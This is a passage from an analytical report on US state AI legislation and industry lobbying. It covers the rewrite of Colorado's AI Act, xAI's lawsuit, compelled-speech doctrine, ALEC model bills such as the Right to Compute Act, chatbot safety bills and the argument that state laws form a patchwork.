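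- no duty on companies to report their own problems to the attorney general
- a chance for consumers to report concerns to the attorney general, in place of their right to appeal a decision
- a start date in 2027

Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025) asked for a delay "at a minimum" and recommended separate rules for each sector instead of a general AI law. The letter is dated December 17, 2025, but was evidently written a year earlier.

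Thirteen consumer, labor and civil rights organizations told the task force, in the Public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, that many of the provisions business wanted to reopen were already compromises. An earlier draft, for example, had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". Consumer groups rejected that and settled for an exemption limited to trade secrets. The organizations said that if business reopened such points, they would push for changes in the other direction, including a right for individuals to sue.

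The coalition's most important argument was against narrowing the law's scope. Business groups wanted the law to apply only when software played a larger part in a decision. The coalition replied that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company uses such software. Under that narrower scope, a company could privately conclude that its software was only one factor, disclose nothing, and never have to defend that conclusion. The coalition pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which covers only software that largely replaces human judgment. Researchers had found that employers almost entirely ignored it. Some of those employers may not have used covered software, but outsiders could not check, which supports the coalition's argument.

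In 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have cut the law's duties for developers and deployers and given some small businesses until 2029 to comply, according to McDermott's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. Technology companies still objected. At a committee hearing on May 5, Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, pleaded for a later start date, KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reported. Rodriguez then asked the committee to shelve his bill, saying that "an industry that's never been regulated has fought this", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A Republican senator proposed a simple delay until January 2027, but Democrats voted it down.

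Because the industry had resisted a friendlier version of the law, it still faced the stricter one, due to start in nine months. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to deal with the AI law, which gave the industry another chance. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, and representatives of 18 other organizations urged Polis and the legislature to pause the law, according to Complete Colorado (2025).

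The talks in August collapsed as well. Rodriguez told the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. He amended his bill so that it only moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. He blamed the technology industry for the breakdown, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado Senate votes to delay AI law*. More than 50 civil society groups warned that further delay would reward "intransigence" in the negotiations, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*. Democrats were also divided, so the industry was probably not the only obstacle.

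Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025) called the outcome a victory for the companies. They had wanted a longer delay and a rewrite of the law, but got only a five-month delay. Still, it gave them another regular session in which to seek changes, and they conceded nothing to get it. Failed talks usually hurt a law's supporters more than its opponents if legislators respond to each failure by postponing the date the law takes effect.

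### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the law. No trade association was a party. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that its chatbot Grok counted as a high-risk system because customers could use it to screen résumés or process mortgages. xAI would then have to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

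xAI's main claim rested on how the law defined discrimination. The definition covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact, but not the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that a developer would have to teach its model to distinguish between discrimination the state disliked and discrimination it favored, and so to express the state's opinions. It added that the definitions were too vague, that the exception violated the guarantee of equal protection, and that the law regulated business outside Colorado.

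The exception gives xAI a plausible complaint about unequal treatment. Its claim about forced opinions is weaker, because the law allowed companies to use AI to promote diversity but did not require it. The law also targeted decisions such as those about jobs and loans, which states have regulated for decades even when employers and lenders express them in words.

The complaint quoted the politicians' own criticism of the law from Polis's signing statement, the joint letter of June 2024, and Weiser's remark in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and "needs to be fixed". The officials had presumably made these statements to reassure businesses, but Weiser, as attorney general, now had to defend the law.

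On April 24 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, the first time the Trump administration had gone to court against a state AI law under the president's December 2025 order. But all three parties asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, because legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. He protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI had not yet filed that request in its final form, so the pause had no fixed end. The court had not decided whether any of xAI's arguments were right.

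### What the replacement changed

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination laws apply, and courts divide liability by fault |
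| Managing risk | Deployers must run a risk management program | No program; companies keep compliance records for three years |
| Impact assessments | When a deployer starts using a system, and every year after | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Developers must report discrimination risks within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Information for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations and discrimination risks | Uses, training data, limitations and risks |
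| Unfavorable decisions | Explanation, correction of data and appeal to a person | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct most violations |

Law firms disagree about whether the requirement to notify consumers before a decision still applies. Lowenstein Sandler says it ended. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) both describe notice before use as a continuing duty, and Rodriguez's supporters presented it as a central part of the new law. Taft and DLA Piper are probably right.

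The business groups got several changes they had requested in December 2024: the 2027 start, time to correct violations, and an end to self-reporting. They also got a larger change they had not requested then, the removal of the duty of care and the programs and assessments that supported it. The reliance on existing civil rights law closely resembles what Chamber of Progress had recommended from the beginning. But consumers kept a right to human review, which the groups had wanted to replace with a right to complain to the attorney general.

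Consumer groups did better on the law's scope. The new law refers to automated decisions instead of AI, as they had wanted. It applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in the outcome, so having a manager make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt an employer. But the law exempts many everyday tools, and much of it doesn't apply to companies in some heavily regulated industries. It also voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover the cost of another's discrimination, so a software vendor can't use its terms of sale to shift that liability to customers.

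In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a member of the coalition, emphasized the loss of what it called important safety and testing requirements. It also noted that individuals still cannot sue under the law. The governor's office had said in March that its plan had broad support from industry and consumer advocates. If so, some advocates may have accepted it because they expected worse. Rodriguez called his original law "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

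The main practical difference is when anyone looks for bias. The old law would have required a company to test its hiring software before and during use. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that software was involved and can ask for a review. But one rejection rarely reveals a pattern, so the applicant would need evidence about other applicants, which the new law does not require the company to collect.

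xAI's suit probably did not cause the rewrite. Polis published his plan in March, before xAI sued, and legislators had already tried twice to amend the law. The suit may have made them less willing to let a third attempt fail. National Law Review attributed the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The pause in enforcement, however, had removed the June deadline, so legislators could have waited another year, and they chose not to.

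xAI's lawsuit continued after the law it challenged was repealed. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says that the pause on enforcement also covers the replacement law, and that xAI has until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing rules to request an injunction. Taft counts the 28 days from the repeal instead. On Chambers' reading, enforcement could begin well after January 2027. The new law may be harder for xAI to challenge because it drops the duty of care and the disputed definition. It also exempts consumer chatbots whose terms forbid their use in consequential decisions, so xAI may be able to exempt the consumer version of Grok by changing its terms.

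### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment restricts a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Many AI safety laws require companies to publish information, which makes a compelled-speech argument attractive to the laws' opponents. Patrick Hedger made this argument for NetChoice in the June 2025 letter against New York's RAISE Act, saying that requiring developers to describe how they "reduce the risk of critical harm" forces them to speak about the dangers of their own products.

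The letter relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The case concerned a California law that required online companies to report how their services might expose children to harmful material and how they would reduce the danger. The court kept that requirement blocked because it would make companies give opinions about potential harms, rejecting the state's argument that it was regulating business practices rather than speech. xAI's complaint cited older Supreme Court cases for the same principle. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court held that forcing someone to say what they otherwise would not changes the content of their speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it allowed a web designer to refuse to create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

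If a court accepts this argument, the state normally has to prove that its rule serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. Few laws pass that test. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, the Supreme Court has applied a much easier test to some commercial disclosures. A state can require a business to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. This is why sellers generally can't use the First Amendment to avoid listing ingredients.

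A developer's safety plan falls somewhere between an ingredients list and the California reports. Much of it is factual, such as which tests the company runs and who can access the model's weights. The harms it covers are physical or financial, whereas the California law asked companies to judge whether other people's speech was bad for children. These differences are a good reason to doubt that *Bonta* settles the question. But a developer still has to decide which dangers are serious enough to discuss, and the industry's own letters show that this judgment is controversial. A court might therefore uphold a duty to describe tests but block a duty to evaluate catastrophic risks.

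In California and New York, the associations helped persuade legislators to replace limits on releasing dangerous models with duties to publish safety plans. Those duties are more exposed to a compelled-speech challenge than a ban on release, which doesn't require the developer to say anything. If NetChoice's argument succeeded in court, states that wanted to regulate frontier AI might have to return to the direct restrictions that the industry liked least.

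### Which laws the trade groups have challenged

NetChoice has sued often, but mostly over social media and other online services. On November 13, 2026, it announced a challenge to a New York law that requires warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). At the time, its website listed 27 cases, four of them brought jointly with CCIA, against 18 states and the city of Chicago. None of the listed titles identifies an AI law as the target. Later that month, NetChoice sued over New York and Vermont laws on children's use of online services (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

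Some of these cases could influence how courts treat AI laws. Minnesota requires social media companies to disclose how their algorithms evaluate and rank posts. NetChoice argues that ranking posts is like a newspaper editor's choices and that the state cannot make companies explain it, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. In a separate suit over warning labels, NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relied partly on an order the group had won against a similar Colorado law. Colorado has appealed that order.

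NetChoice's success has become less reliable, however. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law for social media while NetChoice's challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a similar case. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, attributed the decision to a "moral panic" about children and social media. These rulings don't directly show how courts would treat frontier-model laws, which regulate developers' safety practices and don't limit what anyone can read. But neither NetChoice nor a state defending an AI law can still assume that NetChoice will win.

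The closest thing to a trade group's suit against a state AI law was the National Retail Federation's 2025 challenge to a New York pricing law. When a company uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price, the law requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." It covers pricing algorithms whether or not they use AI, and it does not address catastrophic risk. The federation argued that the notice was compelled speech. Judge Jed Rakoff found the notice factual and uncontroversial and dismissed the case in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025).

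The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting them. The state replied that the notice is "reasonably related" to helping customers make informed purchases, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. EPIC supported the state. The U.S. Chamber's case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending. The decision would bind the federal trial courts that hear any challenge to the RAISE Act, while those courts could consider *Bonta* but would not have to follow it. A victory for the state would help more with laws that require a short, true statement, such as Colorado's new notices, than with laws that require a long safety plan.

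xAI has been more willing than the associations to challenge AI laws directly. It also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The company accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing such images without consent, but argued that the law also covers satire and harmless pictures, according to MPR News (2026). The court refused an immediate temporary order and scheduled a hearing for August 19, 2026, on a longer-lasting injunction, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt to block Minnesota’s* (2026).

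As of early December 2026, no trade association appears to have sued over California's SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or either Colorado law. This may be partly because the main duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. An association also usually has to show that a law would harm at least one of its members, which is harder when leading developers have publicly supported the law and already publish similar safety plans.

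## Model bills offered to state legislators

A model bill is legislation that an outside group drafts for legislators to introduce. It gives a legislator with a small staff a finished text. It also lets the group choose the definitions, whereas letters, veto requests and lawsuits respond to text that someone else wrote. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members are conservative legislators and companies, is the best-known publisher of model bills, but companies, civil rights groups and consumer advocates also write them.

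A model bill can spread to many states. ALEC (2013) counted 29 states with laws based on its model policy for internet telephone service, and 11 whose laws drew at least partly on its model for wireless towers. These are ALEC's own figures and may be too high. Far fewer states have so far passed laws based on its AI models.

### How a tax bill went through ALEC

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, drafted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. ALEC's members voted to adopt it at their annual meeting in Indianapolis in July 2025. Both legislators and private-sector members voted, according to the alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). A task force of legislators, companies and policy experts normally develops and vets ALEC's model bills on technology, according to Morabito's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026).

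ALEC then published the text, and any legislator can introduce it after adding the state's own definition of AI. The published copies do not show what the members changed. Both the alliance's copy and ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* skip from finding C to finding E, possibly because of a late deletion or a lettering error.

The act would stop a state from taxing AI differently from other software. It would bar taxes on computing power used for AI, extra taxes on AI subscriptions and special treatment of income from AI. A state could still tax AI companies like any other business. Morabito cites a 2023 New York bill as an example of what the act is meant to prevent. That bill would have put a surcharge on companies that replaced workers with machines or software.

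Most of ALEC's tax act has little to do with safety. But New York's amended RAISE Act makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them. In a state that had adopted ALEC's act, a developer could argue that such a charge was a forbidden tax on AI development. The state would reply that it was a regulatory fee, and would probably win because courts often accept that distinction.

Allied groups then promoted the model bill. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends it to legislators. A report by R Street and the American Consumer Institute praised it along with three other ALEC models, and ALEC publicized the praise. These endorsements are weak evidence of the bill's quality, since the groups already agreed with ALEC about regulation. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance also opposes state AI bills directly. In January 2026 it testified against Washington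 State's HB 2157, partly because the bill would have let individuals sue, according to its *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026).

The tax act seems to have gone no further. As of early December 2026, no state legislator appears to have introduced it.

### The Right to Compute Act and its origin in Montana

The Right to Compute Act, which started as a state bill, has gone further. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank that received a NetChoice grant in 2024, campaigned for SB 212, sponsored by state Senator Daniel Zolnikov. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it in April 2025. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute credit Tanner Avery and his team at the Frontier Institute with getting it enacted. ALEC acknowledges that the Montana law helped inspire its model bill.

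Under the main clause, any government action that limits people's freedom to own computational resources or use them lawfully must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include nearly anything that helps process information, from sensors and software to online platforms. Government actions include laws, rules, permits and tests at every level from the state down to towns.

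ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies most of Montana's law word for word but leaves out the section that requires a risk management policy from organizations that let certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as power plants. Under Montana's law, the policy must take account of a recognized standard. ALEC's text mentions such policies only as something a state may have a compelling interest in requiring. Barkley and Chinault write that the leading right-to-compute laws and proposals combine the right with safeguards for infrastructure, which is true of Montana's law but not of ALEC's model.

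Even Montana's safeguard is light. The organization writes its risk management policy after it has started using the system, and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content are exempt. The title in the enrolled copy of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) still shows "shutdown capabilities" next to "a risk management policy", so legislators apparently dropped a requirement to be able to turn a system off and required a written policy instead. The section also uses language from the high-risk AI bills that supporters of the right to compute oppose. It covers AI that is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term it never defines. In Colorado's 2024 law, the term meant decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, which have little to do with running a power plant.

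### What the test would do to a frontier-model law

NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony on a similar bill, calls the test "strict scrutiny". A state faces the same test if a court accepts a compelled-speech argument. Ordinary business regulation usually needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, so the act would move many rules about computing from the easiest test to the hardest.

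A court would first ask whether the rule restricts someone's lawful use of computing. It would then ask whether the state is pursuing an interest "of the highest order". The act gives four examples: risk policies for infrastructure, fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers. Other interests can qualify. Finally, the state would have to prove that the restriction is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work.

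A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, would be the most vulnerable. Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, but the state would have to show that a ban was necessary even though no model had yet caused such a disaster, and that punishing misuse or requiring disclosure would not be enough. Morabito presents the act as a way to keep agencies focused on "tangible, proven threats", but a catastrophic risk may not be proven until it is too late to prevent the harm.

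California's SB 53 would be safer because it relies on disclosure and lets developers train and release whatever they like. A state could argue that such a law doesn't restrict the use of computing at all, and that disclosure is the less restrictive option the test favors. A yearly audit like Illinois's is a closer case because a developer could call it a condition on using its own computers.

Unlike right-to-compute laws, the compelled-speech argument threatens disclosure duties more than bans. A state with a right-to-compute law, in a region where courts accepted the compelled-speech argument, would have trouble defending either kind of frontier-model law.

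However, the act's wording may be narrower than its supporters think. It applies to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If a court read those words as a limit, the act would cover only rules that already infringed those rights, and would add fairly little to existing constitutional protections. The act would be very broad if the court instead read them as declaring that every restriction on computing infringes those rights.

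A more basic weakness is that the act is an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can generally change. If Montana later passed a frontier-model law that clearly conflicted with the Right to Compute Act, courts would normally follow the newer law. The act declares that the state constitution already contains the right, but courts ultimately decide what a constitution means.

The act can bind state agencies, counties and cities much more effectively, since they can't repeal it. Ohio's HB 392 is addressed specifically to these bodies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported critics' concern that the laws would mainly help large corporations by limiting what states and local governments can do about AI projects. The critics are probably right about local governments. A county could still take action against a noisy data center,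 because the act lists such nuisances as a compelling interest, but higher electricity bills might not count as a nuisance.

Two supporters, Barkley and Chinault, imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and cite SB 1047 as a step in that direction. They acknowledge that the bill's thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but object to the precedent of a "permission slip". Lawmakers could lower a threshold later, but SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's approval in advance. Barkley and Chinault also write that states are considering licenses tied to computing power, but do not name any of those states.

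### New Hampshire and the other states

New Hampshire came closest to being the second state with a right to compute. Representative Keith Ammon and four other House members sponsored HB 1124 (text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail*, 2026). At a hearing in January 2026, Ammon had an AI tool give spoken testimony. NetChoice and the libertarian Reason Foundation supported the bill. The foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) argued that it would give innovators a way to seek redress against overly burdensome rules. But neither Montana's law nor ALEC's model expressly creates a right to sue, so under those texts a company would have to use the state's existing procedures for challenging government action.

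The committee backed the bill 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. ALEC's sister organization, ALEC Action, then told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the bill built on ALEC's model and that the state had a "golden opportunity to lead the nation". The Senate voted on May 14, and the bill ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators often use interim study to end a bill without openly rejecting it.

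| State | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Became law in April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House; ended in interim study in 2026 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | The House killed it |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Pending in spring 2026, after a hearing |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Pending in spring 2026 |
| Idaho | Probably S 1067 (2025) | Did not get past the committee stage |

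The constitutional amendment would have been the strongest version because it would have bound the legislature too. The Arizona Legislature worked on a much narrower text, which stops counties from restricting the lawful use of computing power in a home. Like the Frontier Institute, other local think tanks backed bills in their states. The Buckeye Institute testified for Ohio's bill, and the Palmetto Promise Institute promoted South Carolina's. Gizmodo quoted Adam Thierer of R Street as hoping Montana's law would encourage other states "to run with it to counter the fear-based narratives". As of early December 2026, Montana appeared to be the only state with such a law.

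### ALEC's 2024 act and its 2026 toolkit

ALEC's first full AI bill, the 2024 *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the state's attorney general. The office would review the state's existing AI rules for barriers to remove and gaps to fill, and run a "learning laboratory" with companies. A company in the laboratory could get temporary relief from some rules or penalties for up to 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length. The act would expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

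The office could recommend new rules, but only for harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". That standard works for fraud or a faulty medical chatbot, but it would exclude most of the risks that frontier-model bills address. Nobody can show that a catastrophe is non-speculative before it happens, and money cannot redress mass casualties.

The R Street Institute supports the act, but its *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* describes it as requiring agencies to submit inventories of the AI they use. Under the published text, each agency "may" submit one but does not have to.

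The model bill follows Utah's SB 149 of 2024, and Utah's experience is the best argument for it. The state's new office studied AI and mental health, and its recommendations inspired a 2025 law protecting users of mental health chatbots. Such an office can therefore lead to regulation, at least when the harm is familiar and the industry is willing to accept rules.

ALEC's 2026 toolkit combines this act with six other policies.

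| Policy | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Make governments justify restrictions on computing under a demanding test |
| AI Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Ban taxes that single out AI |
| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Confirm that illegal discrimination is still illegal when someone uses AI |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | Extend laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images |
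| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | Extend laws on intimate images to AI-made ones |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Create an advisory office and a program of temporary relief from rules |
| Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions | Endorse existing laws and reject bans on AI |

The two deepfake bills restrict people who make, keep or share the images. None of the seven policies requires the developer of a powerful model to test it, write a safety plan or report incidents. The anti-discrimination act relies on existing civil rights law, the approach that Youngkin preferred in Virginia and that Colorado has since largely adopted.

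Morabito notes that at least 46 states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes since ALEC adopted those two models in 2023. ALEC's texts were not necessarily the source, since legislators of both parties had strong reasons of their own to act and Virginia's law had covered such images since 2019.

### Rules that companies helped to write: privacy and chatbots

ALEC's models mostly limit regulation, but some companies have instead supplied or supported regulation they can accept. The best precedent is in data privacy. Pluribus News reported that industry lobbyists helped write an alternative to California's 2018 privacy law and that more than a dozen states adopted it in some form. Virginia was the first, in 2021, with a law that gave consumers rights to see and delete their data but left enforcement to the attorney general, so individuals could not sue. The industry's text probably spread because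 it gave legislators who wanted a privacy law something to pass.

Chatbot safety bills may be following the same path. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. They shared its basic duties, such as reminding users that a chatbot is not human and preventing responses that encourage suicide. But they differed from Oregon's law in three ways:

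- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots that are housed within another service, which could exclude popular products from Google and Meta.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which the extra rules for children apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

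Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. In Hawaii, Google representative Nahelani Parsons told legislators that the company's Gemini chatbot already had safeguards and suicide protocols, according to Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). Google also suggested changes to the text at a later hearing. Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* reported that nobody spoke against the Nebraska bill at its hearing.

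It is less clear whether Google wrote the common text. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists were using a familiar "playbook" of supplying full bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* includes notices that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm among its federal proposals, so the bills clearly resembled what Google wanted. Google probably influenced the wording in several states, but the evidence doesn't establish that it drafted the bills.

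The trade associations took a different position from Google. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026) objected to the bill's privacy mandates, vague standards and penalties, although Google's parent company is a NetChoice member. Chamber of Progress also criticized the bill, because it thought companies might have to collect more data to identify children. This is fairly good evidence that the associations do not simply repeat their largest members' views.

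Nebraska's governor signed LB 1185 on April 14, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 14 2026* (2026), although Transformer had expected the bill to die in committee. Hawaii's governor signed SB 3001 on July 14 (Green, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, 2026). The Hawaii bill had been amended several times by then, so the law may differ considerably from the version Google first supported. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311* shows that the governor vetoed Arizona's bill.

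Critics of the industry also circulate model chatbot bills. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* treats chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for the harm those products cause. Illinois's HB 5044 takes its text from the model's liability section, and EPIC sent a lawyer to testify for it (EPIC 2026). As with New Hampshire's HB 1124, a group published a model, a legislator sponsored a bill based on it, and the group testified in support.

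### The attack on the Future of Privacy Forum

In early 2025 R Street objected to the role of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy nonprofit, in spreading similar bills. The Forum helped run a working group on AI formed by legislators from many states. Several bills on high-risk AI came out of this effort, including Virginia's HB 2094 and a bill in Texas. Workday, which sells hiring software and was facing a discrimination lawsuit over it, endorsed the effort.

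On January 24, Thierer publicly asked the forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its role in promoting the bills. Polonetsky called the forum a "neutral facilitator". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, also criticized the forum. On February 25, Polonetsky announced that the forum was leaving the working group so that people would keep seeing it as politically neutral. This account comes from a news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas also accused the forum of concealing its work on AI policy.

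The working group's effort then lost momentum. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill in March, and the Texas sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, replaced his with a much weaker version. The forum's departure may have contributed, but consumer groups also disliked the bills, because companies could avoid the requirements by having a person review each decision, even if that person just approved whatever the software recommended.

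R Street had a fair point about openness, because a group that helps legislators develop a particular kind of bill is not entirely neutral, even if it never endorses the result. ALEC, by contrast, openly campaigns for its model bills. But R Street has praised ALEC for helping legislators introduce similar bills in many states, so it could not consistently object to other outsiders doing the same, and its real disagreement was with what the AI bills required.

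### What shared wording can show

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used computer analysis to look for text copied from three model bills. It covered 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The model bills were ALEC's 2024 act, a bill that Workday reportedly wrote and promoted, and the Online Civil Rights Act from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

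The software split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It then scored each pair of sentences for similarity, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

| Model | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
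| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, were close to any of the three models. The civil rights group's model had three times as many matches as ALEC's, but it had been available longer. Five of its matches were in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the model almost section by section. The ACLU had endorsed that bill, so it was not a neutral observer, but the method is the same for every text. Pham and colleagues suggest that critical news coverage may have helped reduce the use of Workday's model in 2025.

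These counts probably miss a lot of influence, because a legislator can reword an idea from a model bill or copy only its key sentence. The right to compute depends mainly on one sentence, and a bill that borrowed only that sentence would fall far below the threshold. The counts also depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Connecticut's SB 2, which a 2024 news investigation had linked to the Workday model, did not qualify under their rule, but an Oklahoma bill that the investigation had not listed did. The researchers also shortened the longest bills to the parts around their search terms, and did not test ALEC's tax act or its Right to Compute Act.

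Matching text also can't show who copied whom. One of ALEC's four matches was from Utah, and ALEC based its model on a Utah law. If that law is the match, ALEC copied the state. Two bills can also resemble each other because their drafters copied from a third, as apparently happened with the lists of exempt software in Montana's act and many other AI bills. A shared sentence doesn't reveal whether a lobbyist supplied it, a legislator found it online or a staff lawyer considered it standard wording. To establish who wrote a bill, researchers need an admission like the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's, or the drafts and emails that public records requests sometimes uncover.

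## The argument that state laws form a patchwork

The trade associations and think tanks say the states are creating a patchwork of different rules, and this is their main reason for wanting Congress to override state law. If every state passed the same model bill, a company working nationwide would have only one set of rules to follow. The patchwork argument is partly right, but it applies much better to laws on chatbots and automated decisions than to the frontier-model laws.

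### The argument in its strongest form

Put together from the opponents' testimony, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers sell the same AI systems in every state and cannot cheaply build a different version for each one.
2. States define key terms differently and impose different duties.
3. Each difference raises the cost of compliance, often without making anyone safer.
4. Much of that cost is the same for a company of any size, so small firms bear it worst.
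5. When following one rule everywhere is cheaper than following several, companies follow the strictest rule of any large state. That state's legislators then set policy for people who cannot vote for them.

Conclusion: Congress should set one national policy on AI and stop the states from adding to it.

The idea that the strictest large state sets national policy comes mainly from Adam Thierer of R Street. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he told a House subcommittee in 2025 that AI companies faced pressure from both the "Brussels Effect" and the "Sacramento Effect". The first is an established term for the way European Union rules shape what companies do worldwide, and Thierer's version applies the idea to California. He also asked the subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements. In *Expert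 Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he called the result "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks".

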